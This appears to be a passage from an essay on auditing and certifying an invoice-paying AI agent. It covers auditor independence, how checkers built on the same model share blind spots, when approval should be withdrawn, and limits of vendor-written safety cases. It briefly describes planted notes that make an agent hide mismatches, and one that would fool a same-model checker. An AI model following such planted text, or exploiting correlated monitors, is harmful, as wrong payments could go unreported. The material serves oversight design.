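The auditor also needs the results the vendor would rather not show. An agent that makes exactly one wrong payment per 1,000 invoices has a 5% chance of passing the ordinary-use test in the table. If the vendor runs the test five times, each time on fresh invoices, and submits only the best result, the chance rises to 23%. The vendor should therefore give the auditor its plan before testing starts, including the thresholds, the permitted exclusions and the stopping rule. Afterward, it should provide a list of every test it ran. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend keeping each problem on record until it is resolved or formally accepted, and testing again after a repair. Several practitioners in their survey added that having a safeguard isn't evidence that it works.

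### Independent auditors and judges

Ghanem and Al-Bander give an auditor three scores from 0 to 3, whereas professional rules usually treat an auditor as either independent or not. The first score depends on who controls and pays the auditor, the second on whether the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit, and the third on who could have altered the evidence undetected. The overall grade is the lowest of the three, so an auditor appointed by a regulator would still get 0 if it used the same model as the agent and relied on the agent's own account of events.

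Shared components matter because two systems built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. In one example, an agent matches invoices with orders and delivery records, and an internal audit team checks its work with a second agent from the same model family. If a planted note stops the first agent from reporting a mismatch, it will probably stop the second one too.

Suppose the agent and the checker each miss a fault with probability *p*, and a share *β* of those misses has a common cause. In the model that Ghanem and Al-Bander adapt from reliability engineering,

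$$\Pr(\text{both miss})=\beta p+\frac{(1-\beta)^2p^2}{1-\beta p}.$$

If *p* is 10% and no misses have a common cause, the agent and the checker both miss 1% of faults, so the checker catches nine in ten of the faults the agent misses. If 90% of misses have a common cause, both miss 9% of faults, and the checker catches only about one in ten. The table uses their assumed values of *β*, again with *p* at 10%.

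| Checker | Assumed share of common-cause misses | Agent's missed faults that it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Same model and tools | 90% | 10% |
| Different version of the model, some shared tools | 70% | 29% |
| Different vendor's model and tools | 46% | 51% |
| Several vendors' models plus a fixed rule-based check | 5% | 86% |

Only the 46% figure comes from measurements of language models. In a cited study, nine AI judges from seven model families provided about as much information as two independent votes. Those judges rated text rather than auditing, so even this figure may not apply to audits.

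Ghanem and Al-Bander also assume that an internal team reports 60% of the faults it finds and an outside firm 90%. On these assumptions, an outside firm that uses the agent's own model family catches and reports about 9% of the faults that are hardest to detect, compared with 52% for an internal team that uses different models, a rule-based check and tamper-proof records. The exact figures depend heavily on the assumptions, but they are right to warn that hiring an outside firm achieves little if its main tool is the same language model.

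The wholesaler's auditor should therefore compare accounts and amounts with ordinary code, use another vendor's model to check free text, and have a person read a sample of complete runs. People aren't fully independent either, since they may miss the same difficult cases. The auditor should also report how often each checker raises a false alarm. Ghanem and Al-Bander insist that a named person, not an AI system, sign the opinion and have the authority to withhold it.

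### When to withdraw the approval

The wholesaler should stop the agent and withdraw its approval at once if:

- money goes to an account missing from the supplier's record;
- somebody finds a way to order transfers without passing the payment check;
- the auditor learns that the vendor hid or altered test results.

A single wrong payment doesn't refute a claim about a rate. Even if the ordinary-use claim is true, there could be about four wrong payments in a month, and at that rate nine or more would occur by chance in fewer than 3% of months. The wholesaler could therefore start a new assessment whenever a month has nine or more (another invented threshold), and still investigate every wrong payment that breaks none of the absolute rules.

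Other events should trigger a new assessment even if nothing has failed. Levy and Berger list new model versions, new tools, and changes to data sources and permissions. They also treat an agent without a valid owner as not ready for use. Owotogbe and colleagues add newly discovered attack methods and changes to the safeguards. One practitioner in their survey warned against repeating the assessment after every minor change, and the researchers agree that its scope should match the importance of the change. If a new attack appears, for example, the auditor can repeat the attack tests without rerunning all 4,742 ordinary invoices. The approval should also expire, here after six months, because some changes will go unnoticed.

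### Whether to trust a case written by the vendor

Supporters of a limited certificate can point out that this case is narrow. It covers one version of the agent at one wholesaler for six months, and simple software blocks the most dangerous kind of payment. Excluding the attacks, the sampled tests take about 7,900 runs. At one minute per run, 100 copies of the agent would finish them in about 80 minutes. Without a written case, the wholesaler would still depend on the vendor's assumptions, but it would have no list of them to check.

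Critics reply that the vendor chooses the claims, the evidence and the doubts, and will tend to think of doubts it can answer. For example, a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official review, published in 2009, found that a safety case drawn up largely by the manufacturer had missed the danger, partly because the people involved assumed that an aircraft with such a long service record was safe. A thorough-looking document can also discourage further questions. The wholesaler's manager may see the word "approved" and never read the column listing what remains unshown.

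The critics are right about who should look for the doubts, but who produced the evidence matters less for some claims than for others. Anyone with the code can recheck the proof about the payment software, whoever wrote it, although someone other than the vendor should search for other routes to the bank. The auditor can also draw its own sample of invoices. The claim about planted instructions depends most on who runs the test, because a vendor can get a good result by hiring weak attackers.

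A bounded certificate therefore seems defensible now if a team chosen and paid by the wholesaler or its insurer writes the list of defeaters, selects the test invoices and runs the attacks. If the vendor does all of this itself, the case is still a useful list of things to check, but the wholesaler shouldn't rely on it to approve payments.

Researchers could measure how much false confidence such cases create by planting known flaws in several copies of an agent and giving each copy, with a well-written case, to several audit teams. One flaw might be a payment check that compares only the first 18 characters of an account number. Owotogbe and colleagues propose a related study in which several auditors assess the same system, some with the 44 requirements and some without. Until such trials are run, nobody knows how many serious flaws an auditor would miss after reading a persuasive case.
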